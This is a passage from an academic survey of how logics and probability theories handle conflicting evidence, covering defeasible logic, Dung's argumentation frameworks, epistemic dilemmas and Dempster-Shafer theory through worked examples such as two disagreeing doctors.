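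Pollock treats a fair lottery as another case of collective defeat. As in van Benthem and Pacuit's models, we should not conclude that any particular ticket will lose, though we can still conclude that it is very unlikely to win.

A further problem arises if we learned about the lottery from a newspaper. If we could conclude that every ticket will lose, it would follow that the newspaper was wrong about there being a winner. Pollock's own 1986 theory wrongly cast doubt on the newspaper's report. The labellings avoid this because one ticket's argument fails in each of them, so none supports the claim that all the tickets will lose.

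This method treats all reasons as equally strong, but if Jones is much more reliable than Smith, we should believe Jones. Pollock concedes that his 1995 attempt to allow for such differences was incorrect.

### Conclusions that every extension supports for different reasons

Sceptics disagree about whether to accept a *floating conclusion*, which is a conclusion that opposed arguments share. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both hawks and doves are politically extreme. Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, is then extreme in both extensions, but for incompatible reasons. Horty credits the example to Matthew Ginsberg, who thought that Nixon should certainly count as extreme. Pollock rejects floating conclusions because he requires a conclusion to have at least one undefeated argument.

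Horty also argues against accepting them. In his example, a man's parents are about to die, and each has half a million dollars. He can reserve a yacht by paying a large deposit, which he will lose unless he inherits at least one of their fortunes. His brother writes that the man will inherit their mother's money but not their father's. His sister writes that he will inherit their father's money but not their mother's. Both siblings have always been reliable, and if either is right, he will inherit half a million dollars. Should he pay the deposit?

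He should hesitate, because the siblings cannot both be right but can both be wrong. Their disagreement shows that at least one very reliable person has made a mistake, so it is no longer far-fetched that neither parent is leaving him anything. But one of the two doctors must be right. If it is certain that people with the patient's rash should avoid strong sunlight whether or not they are infected, the patient can safely follow that advice before anyone resolves the disagreement.

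### Blocking and propagating ambiguity

Collective defeat does not settle whether a disputed claim can count against anything other than its own denial. Touretzky and colleagues test this by extending the Nixon diamond. In their version, pacifists are normally anti-military, football fans normally are not, and Nixon is a football fan. The only argument against concluding that Nixon is not anti-military relies on the disputed claim that he is a pacifist.

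The same test works for the patient with two doctors. Suppose that this patient is also a regular blood donor, and that there are four default rules of equal strength:

1. If the first doctor finds an infection, the patient is infected.
2. If the second doctor finds no infection, the patient is not infected.
3. Blood from a regular donor is safe to use.
4. Blood from an infected patient is not safe to use.

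Only rule 4 counts against the safety of the blood, and it depends on the contested claim that the patient is infected.

Maher (2002), in *A Model-Theoretic Semantics for Defeasible Logic*, describes a logic in which the blood comes out safe. The logic descends from work by Donald Nute, who designed it to run quickly on computers. To prove that the blood is safe, one has to do three things:

- Find a rule for "safe" whose premises one can prove. Rule 3 qualifies, because the patient's record as a donor is a known fact.
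- Check that "not safe" does not follow from known facts and exceptionless rules alone. It doesn't.
- Deal with every rule for "not safe", either by finding a stronger rule on the other side or by showing that one of its premises is unprovable.

Rule 4 needs the premise that the patient is infected. Rules 1 and 2 are equally strong, so one can show that neither "infected" nor "not infected" is provable. Rule 4 therefore cannot be applied, and it follows that the blood is safe. Logicians call this *ambiguity blocking* because the doubt about the infection does not carry over to whether the blood is safe.

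In a logic with *ambiguity propagation*, one can discard rule 4 only by showing that its premise doesn't even have *support*. A claim has support if some chain of rules leads to it and no stronger rule overrides that chain. The first doctor's report supports "infected", so rule 4 still opposes rule 3, and neither "safe" nor "not safe" follows. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* switches between blocking and propagation by changing a single clause. Similarly, *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) compares a logic of each kind and finds that their semantics differ in just one definition.

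| Reports in the record | Is the patient infected? | Is the blood safe? (blocking) | Is the blood safe? (propagation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doctor's report | No conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Both doctors' reports | No conclusion | Yes | No conclusion |
| Both reports, with the second discredited | Yes | No conclusion | No conclusion |

With blocking, two opposed reports have the same effect on conclusions about the blood as no report. With propagation, the first report can still cast doubt on the blood, even though it cannot establish an infection while the second opposes it. Even with blocking, the first report counts again once the hospital discredits the second doctor. A defender of cancellation who accepts that the first report survives must therefore still choose between blocking and propagation.

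Propagation fits well with moderate versions of both views. There is support for both "infected" and "not infected", as defenders of gluts say, but neither is provable, as defenders of cancellation say. BLE and LETJ also let the conflict spread, but there it produces a second glut. If we write the last two rules as "if" statements in these logics, there is evidence that the blood is safe and evidence that it is not.

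### Which answer is better

Touretzky and colleagues suggest an argument for propagation. We have not ruled out that Nixon is a pacifist, and if he is, he could be anti-military. But he is also a football fan, so he might not be. We should therefore reserve judgment on both whether he is a pacifist and whether he is anti-military. A sceptic who reasons this way never draws a conclusion that any credulous extension contradicts.

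Billington (2017), in *Principles and Examples of Plausible Reasoning and Propositional Plausible Logic*, explains why many people prefer the blocking answer. If we knew that the patient was infected, the evidence for and against the safety of the blood would be equal. But infection is only one of two equally supported possibilities, so the case against the blood is weaker than the case for it, and "safe" is the better-supported conclusion.

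Suppose a regular donor's blood is safe 90% of the time if the donor is uninfected and 50% of the time if the donor is infected. If the donor is as likely to be infected as not, the blood has a 70% chance of being safe. Billington is right that the blood is more likely to be safe than not, but no hospital should use blood with a 30% chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose that rule 4 is stronger than rule 3, so that an infected donor's blood is safe only 10% of the time. The chance that the patient's blood is safe falls to 50%, but in Maher's logic it still follows that the blood is safe. Rule 4 can't defeat this conclusion, however strong the rule is, because its premise is unprovable. Blocking therefore doesn't always give the best bet either.

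Longer chains of rules make blocking look stranger. In our example, the infection is undecided, but the safety of the blood is decided. If we add one rule that starts from "safe" and another that opposes it, the next claim is undecided, and the claim after that can be decided again. According to *A flexible framework for defeasible logics*, Lynn Andrea Stein argued that blocking produces unnatural patterns of conclusions in extensions of the Nixon example. Propagation has the drawback of leaving more questions open, since one disputed report can cast doubt on everything that depends on it.

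Billington thinks that blocking is appropriate if the benefit of being right outweighs the penalty for being wrong, and propagation if the penalty is greater. Billington matches blocking to the "balance of probabilities" that Anglo-American courts require in civil cases, and propagation to proof "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases. A logic should therefore offer both, and its users should say which one they used. On this advice, a hospital about to transfuse blood should use propagation.

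Sometimes one case calls for both standards. In an example from *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017), there is no way to determine whether a defendant was responsible. If blocking is used throughout, it follows that the defendant is not guilty and is therefore entitled to compensation. To prevent this, the paper lets a rule specify the standard its premise must meet. The defendant then gets compensation only if "not guilty" is provable with propagation, but the rest of the reasoning about compensation can still use blocking.

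### Dung's argumentation frameworks

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a simpler way to represent such conflicts. A Dung framework leaves out what the arguments say and records only which arguments attack which others. The patient's case has four arguments:

- I: the first doctor found an infection, so the patient is infected.
- N: the second doctor found none, so the patient is not infected.
- U: the first doctor found an infection, so the patient is infected, so the blood is unsafe.
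- D: the patient is a regular donor, so the blood is safe.

I and N attack each other, and so do U and D. N also attacks U, because U depends on the infection.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if the set attacks everything that attacks that argument. There are several ways to define an acceptable outcome, and two matter here.

- To find the *grounded* outcome, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that the set so far defends, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
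- A *preferred* outcome is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that defends all its members. It must also be as large as possible, so that no further arguments could join it without breaking these conditions.

Every argument in the patient's case has an attacker, so the grounded outcome is empty. There are three preferred outcomes, {I, U}, {I, D} and {N, D}. D is missing from {I, U}, so a sceptic does not conclude that the blood is safe, which is the propagating answer. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) likewise finds an empty grounded outcome for the original Nixon diamond, and two preferred outcomes, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

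If the hospital reports that the second doctor used the wrong chart, we can add an unattacked argument M that attacks N. The grounded outcome now contains M and also I, which M defends. It contains neither U nor D, because they still attack each other. So the patient is infected and the safety of the blood is undecided, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Dung's frameworks don't handle a single self-contradicting source well, because a contradictory argument attacks itself. *Presumptive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Setting* (Frittella, Kozhemiachenko and Verheij, 2023) gives the example of a witness to a bank robbery who reports seeing the robber leave by the lift but also says the lift had been out of order for half a year. The paper uses an extension of Belnap's four-valued logic to keep such testimony. An argument is *positively conclusive* if every testimony that supports its premise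 also supports its conclusion. It is *strongly conclusive* if, in addition, none of those testimonies denies the conclusion. Arguments from the same premise for a claim and for its negation can both be positively conclusive, so the system can accept a contradiction by the weaker standard, but they can never both be strongly conclusive.

### Conflicts between rules for belief

Similar conflicts arise between rules about what to believe. In *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, Knoks considers the rules "believe what you perceive" and "believe what reliable people tell you". If an object looks red and a reliable friend says that it is blue, a person who follows both rules has to believe both that it is red and that it is blue. One solution is to write exceptions into the rules. Another is to treat each rule as providing only a weighted reason for a belief. In Knoks's version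 of this approach, a rule is binding only if no rule for the opposite belief applies with at least as much weight, so if the two rules have equal weight, neither is binding.

This is a weak form of cancellation. Without a binding rule, the person is not required to hold either belief, but nothing so far requires them to suspend judgment. A defender of Lo Guercio and Szmuc's view would have to add a rule requiring the person to do so.

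Some conflicts are harder because they involve the requirements of rationality themselves. In a case discussed by Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Sherlock Holmes correctly concludes from the clues that the maid committed a murder. He then learns that Professor Moriarty put a drug in his tea. In 95% of detectives, the drug distorts the ability to assess evidence without their noticing. Holmes is one of the 5% who are immune, but he has no way of knowing this. Two plausible requirements now conflict:

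1. Holmes ought to believe whatever his total evidence supports.
2. He ought not to believe something while also believing that his evidence does not support it.

The clues support believing that the maid is guilty. The news about the drug supports believing that his evidence does not show that she is. If his total evidence still supports both beliefs, he ought to hold both under the first requirement. Under the second, he ought then to give up the belief that she is guilty. So he ought to believe that she is guilty and also ought not to.

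#### Accepting the dilemma

Some philosophers accept that Holmes is in an *epistemic dilemma*, where a person violates a requirement of rationality whatever they believe. Leonard and Cariani, in *Normative indeterminacy in the epistemic domain*, list Graham Priest and Nick Hughes among them. This view allows something like a glut of requirements, since "Holmes ought to believe it" and "Holmes ought not to believe it" can both be true without contradiction, just as E(A) and E(not-A) can. But Holmes needs to know what to believe, and on this view every option violates a requirement.

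#### Conflicting ideals

David Christensen's *conflicting-ideals* view holds that in some situations nobody, however clever, can live up to every ideal of rationality. Knoks shows that Christensen can hold this view without accepting dilemmas, though many readers take him to accept them. Knoks treats each requirement as a defeasible ideal and asks which ideals a person can satisfy together before deciding what the person ought to do.

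He compares Holmes to someone who has accidentally promised each of two twins a private dinner on the same evening. This person cannot keep both promises but still ought to keep one. Holmes likewise faces three demands: to believe that the maid is guilty, to believe that his evidence does not support her guilt, and not to hold these two clashing beliefs together. He can satisfy any two of these demands, and each way of doing so involves holding at least one of the beliefs. So he ought to hold at least one, and he is fully rational if he does, although he falls short of an ideal.

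We can't treat the two doctors this way, because keeping one promise is better than keeping none, whereas believing one of two equally good reports is no better than waiting for a third. If "believe the first doctor" and "believe the second doctor" were ideals like the two promises, it would be irrational for the patient to suspend judgment instead of believing one of them. Knoks avoids this result because his ideal is to follow the *total* evidence, so a single doctor's verdict does not create a demand of its own.

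Knoks adds weights to answer the worry that his view leaves Holmes too much freedom. A person who has promised to have dinner with a friend ought to save a drowning child even if it means breaking the promise, because saving the child matters more. Similarly, the details of Holmes's case may settle which ideal matters more. Knoks thinks that if a security camera filmed someone who looks just like the maid committing the murder, Holmes may believe she is guilty despite the drug.

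#### Indeterminacy

Leonard and Cariani reject both the version in which Holmes may choose and the version in which weights always decide. They object that free choice is an extreme form of permissivism and that it permits bad reasoning. Someone with good evidence of being biased could ignore it, trust the original judgment, and infer that the bias had no effect. Against the version with weights, they describe Sammy, who thinks that Carl has been rude on three occasions but has also taken tests that suggest a bias against people like Carl. Even with the details filled in, they see nothing that settles which consideration should take priority.

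On their own view, what rationality requires is then *indeterminate*. Sammy determinately ought to satisfy one of the largest consistent combinations of rules, but there is no fact about which one, and no combination is determinately permissible. The formal definition is sceptical, because something is determinately required only if every way of settling the priorities requires it. The requirement to satisfy one combination or another is therefore a floating conclusion. But Horty's objection to floating conclusions doesn't apply here. The siblings' disagreement made both of their letters less trustworthy as reports, but rules are not reports, so a conflict between them doesn't weaken them in that way.

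Leonard and Cariani's system also handles cases where the only source opposing a piece of advice is disputed. Suppose a family trusts an academic and a priest equally, and a fitness coach slightly less. The academic says masks prevent certain infections, the priest says they don't, and the coach says purple masks do. Discarding the coach's advice because the family trusts the priest more would ignore the academic's disagreement with the priest. The system therefore keeps two possible resolutions, one that accepts the advice of the academic and the coach and one that accepts only the priest's.

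#### Simion's doubt

In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion (2024) doubts that there are any epistemic dilemmas. She argues that a conflict between norms is a dilemma only if neither norm takes precedence. A norm can take precedence by outweighing the other, by undercutting it, or by being the norm from which the other derives. Her example of a real dilemma comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. With beliefs, there is usually a third option. If two equally reliable people contradict each other, Simion says, the right response is uncontroversially to suspend judgment, so there is no dilemma.

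Simion uses the same approach for conflicts like Holmes's. In her version of one of Leonard and Cariani's examples, a logic student named Anna is certain of a statement that is a logical truth. Anna's professor then tells her that she has taken a drug that leaves people right only 50% of the time, though the drug was a placebo. Simion thinks the news partly undercuts Anna's reasoning and leaves her with equal support for the statement and its negation, so she should suspend judgment. But Leonard and Cariani's case includes a rule that Anna's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, which require certainty about every logical truth, so she breaks that rule if she suspends judgment. Simion's answer therefore works only if the news about the drug takes precedence, which a defender of dilemmas will deny.

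Simion also says that a real dilemma about belief would need a strong *epistemic* reason against suspending judgment. A gunman's threat wouldn't do, because it is a practical reason. In her tentative example, Mary says that a train leaves at 8 a.m., John says that it doesn't, and both are equally reliable. Anna, who is more reliable than either, says that the evidence on the two sides is not equally strong. Simion is not convinced that this is a dilemma, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Anna has not said which side is stronger, so her remark gives no more reason to believe Mary than to believe John, and suspending judgment still looks right. Simion's other version is harder to dismiss, because in it Anna says that it is epistemically impermissible to suspend judgment about the train. But Anna's word is defeasible too, and a traveller who can find no reason to prefer Mary to John has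 some reason to think that Anna is wrong.

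## Balance, amount and conflict in numbers

The default rules of the last section either establish a conclusion or fail to, but evidence also comes in degrees, which we usually measure with probability. Probability theory contains a clear example of cancellation.

### Cancellation in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule describes how new evidence changes the probability of a claim. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A 20% chance of infection, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

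Suppose that each of the patient's two doctors is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. A verdict of "infected" then has a 90% chance of occurring if the patient is infected and a 10% chance if not, so its likelihood ratio is 9. A verdict of "not infected" has a ratio of 1/9. If the doctors make their mistakes independently, the updates are:

- Before any verdict: 1/4, or 20%.
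- After "infected": 1/4 × 9 = 9/4, or about 69%.
- After "not infected" as well: 9/4 × 1/9 = 1/4, or 20%.

The two ratios multiply to 1, so the probability returns to its starting value, which Bayesians call the *prior*. Verdicts of unequal strength don't cancel. If a specialist who is right 99% of the time finds an infection and a student who is right 60% of the time does not, the ratios are 99 and 2/3. The specialist's verdict alone would raise the probability to 96%, and the student's lowers it only to 94%. Lo Guercio and Szmuc say that evidence of unequal strength should behave this way.

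However, equal verdicts return the patient to 20%, not to 50%, so a patient who started out fairly confident of being uninfected can reasonably remain so after hearing both doctors. This doesn't contradict Lo Guercio and Szmuc, because the patient's total evidence includes the rate of infection in the population, which favours one side. But the advice to suspend judgment applies only when all the evidence balances, not just the two verdicts.

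A single probability can't distinguish conflict from ignorance. A patient at 50% might have seen no doctor, two who disagreed, or a hundred who split evenly. A regulator who receives only the figure "50%" can't tell which, but a hospital that stores each likelihood ratio separately can. If the hospital discovers that the second doctor read the wrong chart, it removes that doctor's factor of 1/9, and the patient who began at 20% goes back to 69%.

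### Balance and weight

In the 1920s, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how far the evidence favours a claim from how much evidence there is, which he called the "weight of argument". New evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the claim's probability. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's term because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean how far the evidence favours a claim. The philosopher James Joyce drew a similar distinction in 2005 between the balance of the evidence and its weight.

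One number cannot measure both the balance and the amount of evidence. If we know nothing about how a coin is biased, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. If it then lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the probability is still 50%, although we have learned a lot. Karl Popper thought cases like this were a paradox for anyone who identifies rational belief with probability.

Joyce favoured the response that weight affects how *stable* the probability is. Suppose we start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Three heads in a row raise the probability of another head from 50% to 80% if they are the first tosses, but only to about 51% if they follow the 100 tosses that split evenly.

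The conflict between the two doctors doesn't affect stability, though. If the patient starts at 50% and is certain that every doctor is right 90% of the time, a new doctor's verdict of "infected" raises the probability to 90%, whether the patient has seen no doctors before or two who disagreed. We learned about the coin's bias from the earlier tosses, and that bias also affects later tosses, but the patient learned nothing from the first two verdicts that bears on the third.

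Another response is to represent belief by a range of probabilities and let the width of the range reflect the weight of the evidence. Peden defends a measure of this kind and applies it to Popper's paradox. But the doctors example raises the same problem here, because the range can be no narrower after both verdicts than it was before them, even though there is more evidence. If the probability that the patient is infected starts at 10% to 90%, a verdict of "infected" moves the range to 50% to 99%, and an equally strong verdict of "not infected" moves it back to 10% to 90%.

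Ranges also have a problem even when the evidence doesn't conflict. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Roger White and Aron Vallinder object that people who use ranges can get stuck in ambivalence, a problem the two call "inertia". Suppose a patient's range starts with every probability strictly between 0% and 100%. However many doctors find an infection, some starting probabilities are low enough to stay near 0%, so the range never narrows. The patient can avoid this by starting with a smaller range, but has no evidence yet to justify choosing it.

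### What disagreement reveals about the tests

A better Bayesian answer is that the conflict changes the probabilities of *other* claims. In the examples so far, the patient was certain how accurate the doctors were. People are seldom certain of this, and a disagreement gives them reason to think something went wrong.

Suppose the patient takes two tests. Each is sound with probability 0.8, independently of the other. A sound test is right 90% of the time, and an unsound one is right 50% of the time. Before the results are known, the probability that both tests are sound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The first test then comes back positive and the second negative. The table uses a prior probability of infection of 50%.

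| Which tests are sound | Probability before | Chance of these results if infected | Chance if not infected | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Only the first | 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Only the second | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.07 |

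Multiplying each number in the second column by the one next to it in the third and adding the products gives the probability of these results if the patient is infected, which is 0.1476. The same calculation for an uninfected patient also gives 0.1476, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of infection remains 50%.

For the case where both tests are sound, the product is 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.0576. Dividing this by 0.1476 gives 0.39. So the disagreement leaves the probability of infection unchanged but lowers the probability that both tests are sound from 0.64 to about 0.39. The probability that the first test is sound falls from 0.80 to 0.66.

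Disagreement about the infection can also weaken a machine's other reports. Suppose that the machine that ran the first test also reports an allergy, which had a prior probability of 50%, and that the machine is sound for both purposes or for neither. Its report would have made the allergy 82% probable before the disagreement, but makes it only 76% probable afterwards. If the laboratory discovers that the second test was unsound, the effects of the conflict are reversed. The probability of infection rises to 82%, as it would have been with the first test alone, and the probability that the first test is sound returns to 0.80.

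This answer therefore keeps everything a defender of gluts wanted to keep in the case of the discredited doctor, without treating A and not-A as both supported. But it needs a model of how the tests can fail, and the result depends on the model. Suppose the tests share a sample, so that with probability 0.8 both are sound and with probability 0.2 neither is. The same disagreement then lowers the probability that both are sound from 0.80 to 0.59. If the patient is certain that both tests are 90% accurate, the disagreement has no effect on that probability, because two sound tests disagree 18% of the time anyway. Reporting only the probability of infection leaves out how the disagreement affects confidence in the tests.

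### Dempster-Shafer theory

Other approaches record conflict in the numbers attached to A itself. One of the best known is Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A person divides a total of 1 among the possible answers but can leave some of it *uncommitted*, meaning it favours no answer.

Suppose each doctor is reliable with probability 0.8, that a reliable doctor is always right, and that an unreliable doctor's verdict tells us nothing. The first doctor's verdict then puts 0.8 on "infected" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The second doctor's puts 0.8 on "not infected" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. If the doctors are independent, we combine their verdicts by multiplying:

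| | First doctor reliable (0.8) | First doctor unreliable (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doctor reliable (0.8) | Contradiction: 0.64 | Not infected: 0.16 |
| Second doctor unreliable (0.2) | Infected: 0.16 | Uncommitted: 0.04 |

The 0.64 measures the conflict. Because the doctors cannot both be reliable, Dempster's rule discards this 0.64 and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, a step called *normalising*. This gives about 0.44 for "infected", 0.44 for "not infected" and 0.11 uncommitted. The rule assumes that the sources are independent, which would be false if both doctors had relied on the same scan. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises the rule to sources that may depend on each other.

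The earlier calculation gives the same three numbers if a sound test never errs. With a prior of 50%, the probabilities that only the first test is sound, that only the second is, and that neither is become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. A Bayesian divides the 0.11 according to the prior and ends up at 50% for each answer, whereas Dempster-Shafer theory needs no prior and leaves the 0.11 uncommitted. The *belief* in an infection is then 0.44, and its *plausibility*, the upper limit on that belief, is 0.56.

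When there is no evidence about a patient, each answer has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so Dempster-Shafer theory separates conflict from ignorance even after normalising. It also reflects the amount of evidence, since with two doctors on each side the result is 0.49 for each answer and only 0.02 uncommitted. But normalising removes the size of the conflict, so a single doctor who divided belief in these proportions from the start would produce the same numbers.

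### Zadeh's objection and the replies

*Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* notes that a 1984 review by Lotfi Zadeh set off much of the discussion of conflicting evidence in this theory. In his example, two doctors agree that a patient has exactly one of three conditions. One puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The other puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The doctors overlap only on the tumour, with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and normalises by dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Zadeh concluded that normalising hides an important fact, that the doctors disagree almost completely.

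The rule can be defended on the grounds that the first doctor gave no weight to concussion and the second gave none to meningitis. If we trust both doctors to rule out those conditions, a tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed. The conclusion is absurd because nobody should trust them that far after such a disagreement.

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that a better model of the case removes the surprising result. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistics package, follows Haenni and finds that meningitis and concussion each keep a plausibility of 0.99, while the tumour's is about 0.02. These convert to probabilities of 49.5% each for meningitis and concussion and 1% for the tumour. Zadeh's own numbers give a similar result if each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and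 0.01 to the tumour, with 0.05 uncommitted.

This reply is convincing about the example, but accepting it means accepting part of Zadeh's point. The conflict of 0.9999 was the sign that the model was bad, and the rule discarded it, so the normalised result did not show the problem.

Others have therefore changed the rule. In the Transferable Belief Model, a version of the theory by Philippe Smets, one usually skips the last step and keeps the conflict. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, justify this from the principle of committing oneself no further than the evidence requires. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the uncommitted part. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* complains that Dempster's rule gives some sources "dictatorial power" and cannot manage conflict between them, and prefers a rule called PCR5, which shares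 the conflict out among the answers that produced it. For the two doctors, the four rules give:

| What happens to the conflict | Infected | Not infected | Uncommitted | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Discarded, and the rest normalised | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | None |
| Moved to uncommitted | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | None |
| Shared between the answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | None |

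The third row comes close to cancellation. If both doctors were certain, Yager's rule would leave everything uncommitted, as though nobody had examined the patient. Dempster's rule would give no answer because it would divide by zero. Only the first row shows how much the doctors disagreed.

All four rows are symmetrical, so they give a patient choosing a treatment no reason to favour one diagnosis. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a more general version of this complaint. He grants that belief functions, the theory's name for such assignments, are a rich language for describing evidence. But he argues that the available decision methods cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them.

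### Four-valued probability

*Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) assigns a probability to each of Belnap's four values. Every claim therefore gets four numbers, for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and conflict, which add up to 1. If a medical record might be in any of 100 equally likely states, and 80 of them support "infected" and 80 support "not infected", then at least 60 must support both, so conflict is at least 0.6.

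Suppose that the first doctor gives a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and the second gives a disbelief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Klein and colleagues describe several ways to combine such reports, including these three:

| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two reports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credulous: take the greater support for each side | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
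| Cautious: take the lesser support for each side | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The credulous rule produces a glut and the cautious rule a gap, so choosing between the two views of conflicting evidence means choosing between taking a maximum and taking a minimum. The framework is neutral between them. Klein and colleagues also describe a pessimist rule, which takes the lesser support for a claim and the greater support against it. They suggest it for someone testing a new drug who worries much more about wrongly calling it safe than about wrongly calling it unsafe.

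The credulous and cautious rules both handle additional reports badly. Under the cautious rule, a report of complete uncertainty overrides all the others, so a doctor who had never examined the patient could erase the verdict of one who had. Under the credulous rule, such a report rightly has no effect, but once a claim is completely conflicted, no later report can reduce the conflict. Agreement between reports also doesn't increase belief. Five doctors who each give "infected" a belief of 0.8 produce the same result as one, because the rule takes the maximum.

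Adjunction raises another difficulty. Suppose one doctor is certain of an infection (A) and the other is certain that there is none (not-A). Neither gives any support to "A and not-A", so someone who takes the greater support for *every* statement gives A a value of 1, not-A a value of 1 and "A and not-A" a value of 0. But Klein and colleagues keep the usual rule that the values of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the values of A and B. "A or not-A" would then have a value of 2, which is impossible. So the credulous rule can apply to A and to not-A, but the support for the joint statement must come from somewhere other than the doctors' reports. Averaging is the only one of these rules that works for all statements at once, and it creates no conflict that wasn't already in one of the reports.

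The framework does distinguish learning that a claim has full support from learning that its negation has none. Suppose the patient starts with the credulous rule's result and then learns that "infected" has full support. Updating removes only the states that don't support an infection, because "not infected" may have support too. Belief becomes 0.25 and conflict rises to 0.75. The conflict ends only if the patient also learns that "not infected" has no support, and belief then becomes 1. Similarly, a conclusive test in LETJ adds a verdict to one side and also excludes the other.

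### Evidence that adds up to more than 1

Rodrigues and colleagues measure the evidence for A and for not-A with two numbers, P(A) and P(not-A), which need not add up to 1. A total above 1 means the evidence conflicts, and a total below 1 means there is too little evidence. For the two doctors, both numbers might be 0.8, for a total of 1.6.

This by itself is much the same as four-valued probability, in which belief plus conflict gives P(A) and disbelief plus conflict gives P(not-A). Rodrigues and colleagues add a measure for ◦A, the statement that the evidence about A is conclusive. They interpret P(◦A) as the degree to which the evidence is reliable and behaves classically. If P(◦A) is 1, then P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1 as usual.

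Conflict limits this measure. The values of "A and not-A" and "A or not-A" add up to 1.6, and neither can be more than 1, so "A and not-A" has a value of at least 0.6. Evidence cannot be both conflicting and conclusive, so P(◦A) is at most 0.4. Similarly, in the Bayesian calculation, disagreement lowered the probability that both tests were sound. The Bayesian figure of 0.39 is close to this limit only by coincidence. The Bayesian calculation gave a value based on assumptions about how tests fail, whereas Rodrigues and colleagues obtain only an upper limit, so someone still has to decide how reliable the evidence is.

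The meaning of the numbers is also less clear. Rodrigues and colleagues insist that they measure the amount of evidence, not anyone's degree of belief, though they allow others to use the system for belief. Their example is a referendum, where people may have information from many sources of varying reliability. But they give no procedure for getting from two medical reports to a figure of 0.8. They reject Dempster-Shafer theory, partly because of Zadeh's criticism, yet that theory at least has a rule for combining reports. Klein and colleagues mention a more concrete interpretation, by Childers, Majer and Milne, in which the numbers are frequencies from two independent samples, one for A and one for not-A, so they need not add up to 1.

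Conflict about one claim should also affect whatever depends on it. In *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1993) give each claim one weight for the strongest argument in its favour and another for the strongest argument against it. The smaller of the two is the level of conflict, and their rule of inference passes it on to conclusions that depend on the claim. This is a graded form of the ambiguity propagation described in the last section. Suppose "infected" has a weight of 1 for and 0.6 against. If an uncontested rule with a weight of 0.7 leads from infection to some conclusion, that conclusion gets 0.7 for and 0.6 against, so it is still slightly favoured. If the rule's weight is only 0.5, the conclusion gets 0.6 on both sides, so neither side is favoured.

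### Pollock's degrees of justification

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, starts from arguments instead of probabilities. If the only relevant arguments are one for A with strength *x* and one for not-A with strength *y*, the degree of justification of A is *x* − *y*, or 0 if *y* ≥ *x*. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, the degree of justification is 0.6 for A and 0 for not-A. If both strengths are 0.8, it is 0 for both.

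The formula follows from three assumptions:

- An unopposed argument keeps its full strength.
- An argument that faces an equal or stronger one for the opposite conclusion gives no justification.
- Adding the same amount to both strengths makes no difference.

By the third assumption, we can subtract *y* from both strengths. The opposing argument then has strength 0, so by the first assumption the other argument keeps its full remaining strength, *x* − *y*. This result depends mostly on the third assumption, which is also the easiest to doubt. It makes strengths of 0.95 and 0.90 equivalent to strengths of 0.05 and 0, although a patient with strong evidence on both sides is in a very different position from one with a single piece of weak evidence.

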